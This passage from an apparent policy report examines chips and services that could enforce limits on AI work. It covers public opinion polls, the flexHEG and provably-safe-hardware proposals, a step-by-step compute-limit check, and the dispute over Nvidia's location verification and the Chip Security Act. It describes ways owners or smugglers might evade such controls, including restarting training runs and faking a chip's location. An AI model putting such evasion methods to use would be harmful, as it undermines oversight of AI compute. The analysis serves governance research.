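| AI Policy Institute | Checks by exporters of advanced AI chips, and reports of signs that chips are going to banned countries or users | 60% | 15% | Exporters and foreign buyers |

The off switch comes closest to a device that stops unsafe work, but respondents only had to agree or disagree that one should exist, without being told how it would work, what it would cost or who would control it. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that some other questions included objections. For example, 59% supported government testing of AI models for national security risks after reading that it might slow American AI and give the government too much influence over companies. These are different proposals, but support for any particular off switch would probably be below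 86% once people heard the case against it.

Only the question about exporters is specifically about AI chips, and it doesn't mention a chip that refuses a job or specify whether the checks would be part of the chip or the exporter's paperwork. A quarter of respondents were unsure, compared with 9% for the off switch. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked about a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI that is smarter than humans. That would limit what hardware people may build, not what a machine will do once someone owns it. The researchers averaged the answers with those to two other questions, about banning smarter-than-human AI and banning sentient AI, so the combined score doesn't isolate views on hardware.

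The results also depend on the alternatives offered. Among the AI Policy Institute's respondents, 57% wanted to ban data centres locally when the only alternative was to allow them with no special rules for AI, but 38% did when the alternative was to allow them with safety rules. Similarly, a temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost heavily to mandatory standards.

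Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a group that warns about AI risks, proposes replacing today's chips with ones that can run only approved AI models. Writing about the November 2026 elections in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that Americans want to pause AI development itself. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they want to slow it, not stop it. Voters who prefer a pause to doing nothing may still prefer safety rules to a pause.

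### The people whose machines would be restricted

Most people in these polls don't own the advanced chips that such rules would cover. The owners are mainly technology companies, cloud providers, governments and research institutions, and none of the polls sampled them as a group. The health research has a similar gap, because Diepeveen and colleagues left out studies of people with a clear vested interest, such as alcohol companies asked about alcohol taxes.

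*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared the views of AI researchers and the public on regulating AI that could have experiences of its own. Immediate regulation was supported by 66% of the public but only 41% of the researchers, with 40% of the researchers opposed. Two-thirds of the researchers rejected an outright ban, compared with 41% of the public. Yet 78% of the researchers and 70% of the public also rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems.

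The researchers may have been less supportive of restrictions because the rules would affect their own work, just as smokers are less supportive of smoking bans. They may also have known more about the subject, or thought conscious AI unlikely. The question didn't cover dangerous uses of AI, and they might have answered differently about those. The study gives some reason to expect less support among the people a rule would restrict, but it can't show how a company would react to limits on its own chips.

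### From approval to behaviour

In the car experiments, people approved of limits that protect others but were much less willing to live with those limits themselves. The experiments could not measure whether people would leave the limits in place, because participants only said what they would buy. The repair surveys suggest the opposite pattern, since most people object to limits on repair but many still buy products that are hard to fix.

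There may be a similar gap in opinion on AI. In an October 2026 poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. So some people could support limits on AI in general but be annoyed by one that interrupts their own work.

Votes are a form of behaviour, and according to Krueger, 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres in 2026 went against the industry. But people who vote against a data centre usually aren't giving up a machine of their own, and they may be more worried about electricity bills than unsafe AI. The votes and polls are better evidence that a government could find public support for restricting AI chips than that the chips' owners wouldn't tamper with the restrictions.

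## Would owners see a chip that blocks unsafe AI work as protection or constraint?

No owner has used such a chip yet. Enforcement hardware, meaning chips or add-ons that check AI work against a rule and block whatever breaks it, still consists largely of policy proposals, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). But two of the proposals are detailed enough to show what owners would gain and lose. Owners' views would depend largely on which functions the chip performs, and on whether the owner is a person with one graphics card or a government with a data centre.

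### A proof for every program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose chips that run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification, a set of requirements precise enough for a machine to check. They use the term "provable contract" for a secure device that makes this check before allowing an action, and "provably compliant hardware" for a machine that works under such a contract. The same idea could apply to drones or to machines that make DNA.

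Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line checker for general mathematical proofs. People could therefore rely on a small, simple checker even if an untrustworthy AI had written both the program and its proof.

AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, but a proof covers only the requirements in its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside the problem of specifying a requirement as broad as not driving humanity extinct. They suggest starting with narrower ones, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

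Owners would notice this chip constantly, because it would check every program. It might also block most of the AI they use now. Today's AI models are neural networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider their inner workings too messy to verify easily. They expect engineers to use neural networks to discover knowledge and then convert it into ordinary code that comes with a proof. Until someone can do this for the most capable models, a strict specification would leave owners with an expensive chip that can run little of the AI they want.

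Owners would not have a choice about the check, because Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require it on all sufficiently powerful hardware. They compare this to the rule that drug companies must show American regulators a new medicine is safe before selling it.

### A second chip that watches the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG that could run most work without interfering. It seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can see all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

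The guarantee processor can verify claims. For example, it can sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It can also enforce rules, which anyone from the owner to a group of states could write, depending on how the makers set it up. To keep the rules current, the device could stop working unless the owner installs an update about every three months.

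### One blocked job, from request to refusal

Suppose a company wants to train a large model on several thousand flexHEG chips, and a rule limits training to 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) unless the company has a licence. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used the same figure to decide which models developers had to report. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the parts of such a check, which could work together like this:

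1. The company lists the chips that will take part. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that only chips on the list can read each other's data.
2. As training runs, the company's software declares each calculation it sends to a chip. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations to check that the declarations are true.
3. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches its records to any data it sends. The processor that receives the data adds those records to its own.
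4. When the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processors check for a licence. The company doesn't have one, so they stop passing data and the training halts.

If the company had declared the whole job in advance, the chips could have refused it before it began.

The records list every chip separately because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The total is 3,000, but if the first chip added that incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000.

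The company might save its half-trained model and reload it as a new job, with the count back at zero. To prevent this, outside data would need either an auditor's approval or a long wait before it could be loaded. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month wait, a company would need at least 30 months to reach ten times the limit by restarting.

A rule based on counting should seldom stop the wrong job, but a rule that has to recognise a type of work is more likely to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. That might be accurate enough to choose which jobs an inspector should look at, but a chip that was wrong one time in twenty would infuriate its owner.

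If the chip blocks a lawful job, the owner may also have to reveal trade secrets to show that the job was lawful. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the owner could reproduce the error with a different, harmless job and show that instead. They want such errors to be rare and the added cost to be small. Their rough guess is that owners could bear an extra 1% or 2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations require it.

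A chip could slow unsafe work instead of blocking it completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow it down only when necessary. Owners might tolerate this better, much as drivers in 1975 were less likely to disable a persistent seat-belt warning than an interlock. Their tolerance would depend on how much the chip slows down. Ansari describes another scheme in which a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance, which for most owners would be as bad as switching it off.

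### What an owner might want from the chip

Theft is a serious worry for companies that train AI, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. A flexHEG device could encrypt the weights before they leave the device and let only particular other devices decrypt them. Like disk encryption on a laptop, this keeps thieves out and lets the owner decide who has access. Chip makers already sell a simpler form of this protection, called confidential computing.

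Owners may also want to prove good conduct. A developer could show a customer that a model had passed a safety test without the tester seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. Researchers have already built a prototype of this with existing hardware. In a workshop report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that chips that can prove their location could also reduce the need for export bans. Makers could then sell to more countries, and buyers there could get chips they might otherwise be refused.

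This kind of proof is valuable only because somebody asks for it. A company that nobody questioned would probably prefer not to report. Voluntary reports can become compulsory in practice, as Schoen warned about ordinary PCs.

The chip could also protect owners from their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an organisation could require that its AI never lie, escape or invent biological weapons, and run only versions that provably meet those requirements. If the owner writes the rule that the chip enforces, the restriction serves the owner, even though it also protects other people.

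But an owner in a hurry may want to relax such a rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think developers would in principle want to supervise their AI properly but may be tempted to interrupt it less to get ahead of competitors. They suggest requiring everyone to use a minimum amount of computing for supervision. Some owners might welcome this, because they could be careful without falling behind.

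### What the chip could do against its owner's wishes

A training limit stops a developer from building a more capable model, which may be why it bought the chips. An operating licence goes further because it can cover any use of the chip. An authority issues the licence for a limited time and can disable the chip by letting the licence expire. Petrie and colleagues explain that a remote off switch has to work this way because an owner could block a "stop" signal from reaching the chip. But an owner running a lawful business might have to stop work because the authority was late in renewing the licence or was in a dispute with the owner's government.

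Location limits are harder to classify as protection or constraint. The chip exchanges signals with a trusted server and uses the delay to estimate its distance from the server, since no signal can travel faster than light. If the chip can't show that it is in a permitted area, it stops working or does less. This could deter thieves, much as Apple's Activation Lock does. But an iPhone's owner can turn off the lock and sell the phone anywhere, whereas the server's operator would decide where an AI chip may work.

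An owner might accept a limit if competitors had to accept it too. Petrie and colleagues suggest "binding commitments", in which owners choose a rule for their own chips, cannot cancel it for a fixed period, and can prove to others that they are bound by it. A developer that feared a reckless race might agree to a training limit on those terms, although it would not adopt one alone. Honest players may accept anti-cheating checks in online games for the same reason.

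The same guarantee processor could perform both functions owners want and functions they don't, just as one component in an Intel laptop supports both disk encryption and copy protection. Someone who buys the device to prevent theft therefore has reason to ask who can change its rules later. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could reliably prevent future updates from adding unwelcome functions.

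### The chip can't tell what its owner intends

Two people could use the same AI model to look for security flaws in the same program, one to repair them and the other to exploit them. The chip performs the same calculations for both, so no rule about the calculations can block only the attacker. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a chip cannot simply detect and prevent malicious use.

Proofs don't solve this problem, because a specification that forbids searching for flaws would stop both the attacker and the person making repairs, and one that allows it would help both. Tegmark and Omohundro are still right that a user can't make an AI do something it provably cannot do.

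Rule-makers would therefore have to restrict something the chip can measure. Aarne and Petrie's options include blocking large training runs without authorisation, allowing only approved models with safeguards, and detecting certain kinds of risky biological data. Each would also catch some legitimate work. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need the same data as someone developing a weapon. 3D printers that block gun parts can also catch legitimate work.

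An authority could instead judge the user, and give licences to hospitals and security companies but not to strangers. This would probably prevent more harm for each lawful job it blocked. But Aarne and Petrie note that anyone trusted to supply this kind of context about users would gain considerable power over who can use the chips. Owners with a good reputation might hardly notice the restriction, while newcomers could find it much harder to get started.

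### Four users, four answers

The answers to the four questions about benefit, rules, keys and control depend on the user. The table answers them for the restriction each user seems most likely to encounter.

| User and likely restriction | Who mainly benefits? | Who writes the rule? | Who holds the key? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist: probably none, or a block on linking gaming cards for AI training | The maker | The maker | The card; the owner cannot read it | The maker |
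| Cloud company: a training limit with licences | The public | One or more governments | The chip; the company cannot read it | The licensing authority |
| Cloud customer: the same limit on rented chips | The public | Governments, plus the cloud company's own terms | The chip; the customer cannot read it | The licensing authority |
| State buying foreign chips: a location limit or an expiring licence | The exporting state | The exporting state, or a group that may include the buyer | The chip; the buyer cannot read it | Whoever runs the location servers or issues the licence |

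The restrictions would probably not affect a hobbyist with a gaming graphics card, which can also run AI. Aarne and Petrie think governments could exempt consumer cards, because recalling the unrestricted ones people already own would be impractical and companies would struggle to gather enough of them for a huge training run without anyone noticing. O'Gara and colleagues also want the rules to target the few developers of the most advanced AI rather than start-ups and academics.

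But makers might also use the technology for their own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have broken Nvidia's terms of service by linking large numbers of its gaming cards to train AI, and that a chip could enforce those terms. This would protect Nvidia's sales of more expensive chips, and hobbyists would have good reason to see it as another form of vendor lock-in.

Cloud companies, which own large numbers of chips and rent them out, have more mixed interests. They can already refuse service to customers who break their rules, and Ansari rates this as the kind of enforcement that works today. If the chip blocked unsafe work automatically, a company could no longer make exceptions for valued customers. But it could show regulators that it was following the law without inspecting its customers' work. It might welcome a rule that also bound its competitors, but it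 would lose business if customers could rent unrestricted chips abroad.

The cloud customer doesn't own the chips, much like an employee with a company laptop. The customer could benefit from encryption that keeps its model secret even from the cloud company. Most customers would never come near a limit on giant training runs. Petrie and colleagues also propose a basic set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights, so that small groups of chips could keep working without a licence. The customers most likely to object are AI developers that rent enough chips to reach the limit.

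A state that buys foreign chips has the most to fear from an off switch. Ansari thinks that with more research, engineers could probably build a way to disable chips remotely, but that many states would find it unacceptable to give someone else that power. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country that designed the guarantee processor could deliberately leave a flaw in it and use the flaw to restrict other countries' chips. They suggest open designs that every side can inspect, or devices with parts from rival blocs.

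The buyer might still accept the restriction if the alternative was no chips. The buyer could also gain access to another country's best AI models, because the exporter could let the buyer run them privately on chips that prevent anyone from copying the models or removing their safeguards.

Powerful states might even see shared limits as protection. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, states kept to an agreement if they could catch cheating early enough that a cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and valued winning the race less than 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. These thresholds come from the model's assumptions, so they show which factors matter but can't be used to predict what real governments would do.

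### Most people would be protected without owning a chip

Copy protection restricted the people who bought music, and the seat-belt interlock annoyed the same people it protected. By contrast, enforcement hardware would protect almost everyone from dangerous AI if it worked, but very few people would own the chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

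Most voters could therefore support such a rule without giving up anything they own. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. Respondents chose policies that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than ones that prioritized innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, American voters preferred required reviews of advanced AI to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Neither survey covered chips that block unsafe work, but both suggest that many people want rules that companies cannot ignore.

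Owners may see such a chip as a constraint. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, although they were keener on government control. Most of these people have never bought a data-centre chip, so they are only a rough substitute for chip owners. The better reason to expect owners to see a constraint is that they would bear most of the cost and inconvenience but share the benefit with everyone else.

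Public approval and owner approval would also have different effects. Congress ended the interlock mandate after drivers wrote angry letters. AI chips have far too few owners for that kind of mass protest, but those owners include some of the world's richest companies, which can lobby, and governments, which can refuse to take part. Owners also physically hold the chips and employ engineers who could try to bypass the restriction, even if the public supported the law behind it.

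Public support could also weaken if a rule made chatbots and other AI services slower, more expensive or less useful, even if few people knew a chip was responsible. Voters may be less willing to accept a chip controlled by a group of states than one controlled by their own government. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation and Americans had no clear preference, but respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

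### From optional feature to legal requirement

Petrie and colleagues don't expect governments to impose the full design at once. They describe a gradual path:

1. AI companies pay for better security to protect their models. Makers combine confidential computing with special network cards, and protect the machines with simple measures such as locks, seals and cameras.
2. Once the design has proved itself, governments require it in some places, such as data centres abroad that use American chips. They might also require it in the chips they buy for themselves.
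3. An AI-related incident, or fear of one, persuades major governments to coordinate. They extend the system to most large data centres, register powerful chips, monitor the factories that make them and agree on a new design that all sides can trust.

Petrie and colleagues based the second step partly on a January 2025 American export rule, but in May 2025 the government said it would withdraw the rule. Nvidia's optional monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, goes no further than the first step.

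Anti-theft locks on phones took a similar route, but owners in California kept control of the locks even after the law required them. On Petrie and colleagues' path, control could pass from the owner to a government and then to a group of governments. A company might buy the chips to keep out thieves and then, after an update, need permission to train its next model. Buyers who expect this may also reject the optional version, even if they want the security.

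Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts work, chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI development. Ansari writes that nobody has yet built a working prototype of an on-chip counter for this purpose.

The closest thing to a legal requirement in the United States is the Chip Security Act, a bill about where exported AI chips go. It would not require any chip to refuse a job. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that exporters could comply through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. In November senators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the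 act as requiring a kill switch.

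## How have chip makers, buyers and governments responded so far?

No chip that blocks unsafe AI work is in use yet. The nearest real test is a dispute over whether AI chips should report their location and whether anyone should be able to switch them off remotely. It started because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and smugglers deliver them anyway. Nvidia at first warned against building controls into chips, but in November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers would have to use a tool that shows where their chips are.

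### The Chip Security Act

In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was planning a bill to verify the location of AI chips after their sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act later that month, and Foster joined members of both parties in sponsoring a House version.

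Under the original bill, a high-performance AI chip would need a "chip security mechanism" before it left the country, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, an American think tank. The mechanism might be a regular check-in with a server to verify the chip's location. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

Some advocates of location checks described them as useful to the owner. CNAS (2025), another think tank, recommended software that would let the owner of a controlled chip prove that it was not in China. An honest buyer in Malaysia could then answer American suspicions. But the buyer would need the proof only because of those suspicions, so the check would mainly serve the American government.

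In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, joined other trade groups in a letter against the bill. They called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of whether the technology would work before Congress legislated. Critics of the bill's 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

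Supporters replied that nobody would have to redesign anything. James Petrie, a designer of flexHEG, said Nvidia's documents showed that its chips already contained the secret key a location check needs, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimated that the software update could take as little as six months and might cost less than a million dollars. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers around the world, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia could easily afford that, so money was probably not its main worry.

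A bigger worry was that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips and might turn to Chinese makers such as Huawei, although Transformer judged that these were still far behind in quality and scale. The White House was less concerned, and in its AI Action Plan, published that July, it told the government to explore location checks for advanced chips.

### China's questions about the H20

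Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to comply with American export limits. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the chip. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the announcement, in which the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

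The regulator gave few details. Nvidia denied building in a backdoor (a hidden way for someone else to get in), and Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, doubted that it had done so deliberately. The Chip Security Act did call for location checks, but not for remote shutdown, and it was only a bill in Congress. According to Transformer, the bill probably fuelled the Chinese complaint anyway, which would mean that a proposal was enough to cast doubt on chips Nvidia was already selling.

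Later that August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to build cases against smugglers. They hid the trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). These trackers were separate devices, so they don't support the claim about the H20. But the report gave foreign buyers a reason to wonder whether servers might come with other hidden devices.

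The inquiry's effect on purchases is hard to isolate. Nvidia told investors that November that large H20 orders had failed to materialise, and blamed both geopolitics and growing competition in China. The Chinese government also wanted companies to use Chinese chips for reasons unrelated to kill switches. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that China's push to make its own chips did not seem to change when the United States later allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. China might therefore have discouraged purchases even if nobody had mentioned tracking. The security complaint may have been a sincere fear, a convenient argument for buying Chinese chips, or both.

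### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia responded in August 2025 with a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that Nvidia's chips had any of these, and addressed both Americans who wanted to add them and foreigners who suspected they were already there. Nvidia's main argument was that if it could disable its chips remotely, a hacker might learn to do so too, including to the chips that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

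Some people had cited "find my phone" and remote erasing as models for controlling AI chips. Nvidia rejected the comparison because those are optional software features that the user controls, while a kill switch wired into the chip would be permanent and outside the owner's control. It likened such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

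The security argument is strong against a secret switch but weaker against a location check that everyone knows about. It also doesn't fully explain why the phone features are acceptable, since Apple's anti-theft lock depends on central servers that a hacker might also attack. The real difference is that the phone's owner decides whether to use the lock. Nvidia had a commercial reason to emphasise this, because customers in China and elsewhere were asking what was in its chips. But owner control is still a sensible standard for judging what Nvidia did next.

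### What Fleet Intelligence reports

By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. That month Nvidia announced the service as an optional tool that data centre operators could use to save power, spot overheating and find failing parts. It repeated that its chips had no kill switches or tracking hardware.

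The Decoder immediately pointed out that a product marketed for managing fleets of chips could also help enforce export limits. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) linked the product's location feature to pressure from Washington and reported that it had drawn scrutiny in Beijing.

Nvidia released the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, to customers in general in 2026 and made it free. Nvidia explains most of how it works:

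1. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine.
2. The agent collects data such as power use, temperature, workload and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's servers. The owner sees the results on a dashboard and can ask for alerts.
3. Once a day, or on request, Nvidia's servers use remote attestation to check that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its built-in software or settings.

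The location estimate comes from signal delays, as in the location limits proposed for flexHEG. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message and gets the chip's reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. A slow reply reveals little about where the chip is, since a busy network also delays replies.

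TechInformed reports that Nvidia's version is rougher than this and resembles the way websites guess a visitor's country. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate that even a purpose-built system would be accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A well-funded smuggler might also fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its key and letting a machine in a permitted country reply in its place.

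Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of H100s and H200s can use the dashboard but can't get the signed check.

Nvidia says the agent only reads data and can't change settings, so it can't disable a chip. The company has published the agent's code so that customers can check this. The agent also doesn't collect the models or data that customers are working with, so Nvidia couldn't use it to detect unsafe AI work.

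### From optional to required

Nvidia came under intense political pressure in November 2026. Press reports linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating over chip smuggling. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from getting around export limits by renting American chips abroad. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

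On November 30, the day before Huang was due to face questions from House members, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are specialist cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. The tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Nvidia gave smuggling as its reason, but the timing suggests that it also wanted to reassure Congress. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement departed from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

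As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also didn't rule out sharing the data with the government outside audits. The tool itself can't impose a penalty, so Nvidia would presumably have to do so by refusing further sales or support.

Nvidia would also be checking customers it profits from. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that an independent organisation certified by the government run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET concludes that such checks are affordable and would give investigators useful leads, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends backing them up with physical inspections.

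### How customers and the industry reacted

Lambda, an American cloud company that tested the optional version early, praised its alerts and reports. Nvidia chose that comment for its own announcement, so it is weak evidence of what customers in general think. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre chips by the end of November. Nvidia has hundreds of thousands in its own cloud fleet alone, so the tool probably covers only a minority of the chips in use, even though it is free. Many owners may already have had monitoring software.

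The best account of a company's reaction to the requirement is *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin said he would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped the company win approval for its customers in the region.

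Rudometkin was less happy about the new export rules, mostly because of the delay and suspicion they brought. Customers who had already passed background checks now faced more paperwork, and Rudometkin feared the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Installing a free program that reports a chip's location is a minor inconvenience compared with waiting for a licence.

This is one company, and it sells chips rather than renting them out, so it would lose more from a missed sale than from a customer's loss of privacy. Still, at least one business in the market considers location reports acceptable in exchange for access.

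The chip industry has been more critical of the bill's tracking requirements in public than Nvidia reportedly was in private with lawmakers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to them with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As the bill's sponsor, Foster has an interest in making this claim, but Nvidia's announcement later that month makes it more believable, at least for a rough check of which country a chip is in.

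### Huang's testimony and the bill's progress

During a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as a way to keep data centres running smoothly. A year later, the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) described it as a technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Huang also told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia would work with the government.

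When Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether the country could trust companies with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. Neither defended the idea that a chip's location concerns only its owner.

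By then lawmakers had loosened the Chip Security Act. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadline. Rehman also objects that periodic inspection, one of the permitted methods, gives smugglers time to hide the evidence if they can predict the date.

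The bill's best chance of becoming law is still as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On the day of the hearing, Scott for the first time backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of early December, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act.

In the new year, Foster plans to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to enforcement hardware than anything in the Chip Security Act, because a chip without a licence might not work.

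### The same tool with a different beneficiary

| Measure | Who mainly benefits? | Who decides whether the owner uses it? | Could it stop a chip from working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence as an optional service | Owner | Owner | No, according to Nvidia |
| Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States | American government | Nvidia | No, according to Nvidia |
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 version | American government | Commerce Department, which picks the method | The bill does not require this |
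| Foster's planned licensing bill | American government | Congress | Probably, if the chip had no licence |

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Fleet Intelligence began to serve a government as well as the owner, and Nvidia announced no new hardware for this. A neocloud in Malaysia can still use the dashboard to find an overheating chip, but it now has to produce location reports for American auditors, and refusing would put its relationship with Nvidia at risk.

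Nvidia had defended phone-tracking features in August 2025 because they are optional and the user controls them. Fleet Intelligence met that standard when it came out. It no longer does for foreign neoclouds, although it is still software and they know it is there. Putting a restriction in software rather than hardware therefore gives owners little protection if they depend on a single supplier that can make the software a condition of sale. Schoen warned of the same risk with ordinary PCs.

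The change also resembles the second step on Petrie and colleagues' path for flexHEG, in which an optional product becomes a government requirement, except that here the company acted before any law required it to. The change came less than a year after the first announcement, so a buyer who installs a voluntary tool can't assume it will stay voluntary for the life of the chip.

Nvidia still opposes kill switches, which could leave an owner unable to use the machine, but it has conceded on location reporting, which burdens an honest owner very little. A chip that blocks unsafe AI work would be a form of disabling, which Nvidia still rejects. Its acceptance of location reports is therefore weak evidence that it would accept such a chip, and the same goes for its customers.

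### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

Export controls serve one country and its allies. The United States wants to keep advanced chips from China, and a Malaysian cloud company that reports its location is helping to enforce a policy it had no part in making. People who propose AI safety limits say these would protect everyone, including the owner and the owner's country. If buyers believe that, they may object less than they do to location checks, especially if the same limits apply to American companies. Nvidia's requirement exempts neoclouds in the United States, so foreign ones have good reason to see it as discrimination.

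Buyers might not believe that a restriction is meant for safety. A Chinese buyer would have no easy way to tell an honest safety rule from a relabeled export control, and China's regulator objected to what it thought the H20 could do, regardless of the purpose. Fleet Intelligence is much less open than the designs Aarne and Petrie suggest for this problem. Foreign owners can read the agent's code, but Nvidia runs the servers and decides who has to report.

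## Could owners be given an override or a say in the rules?

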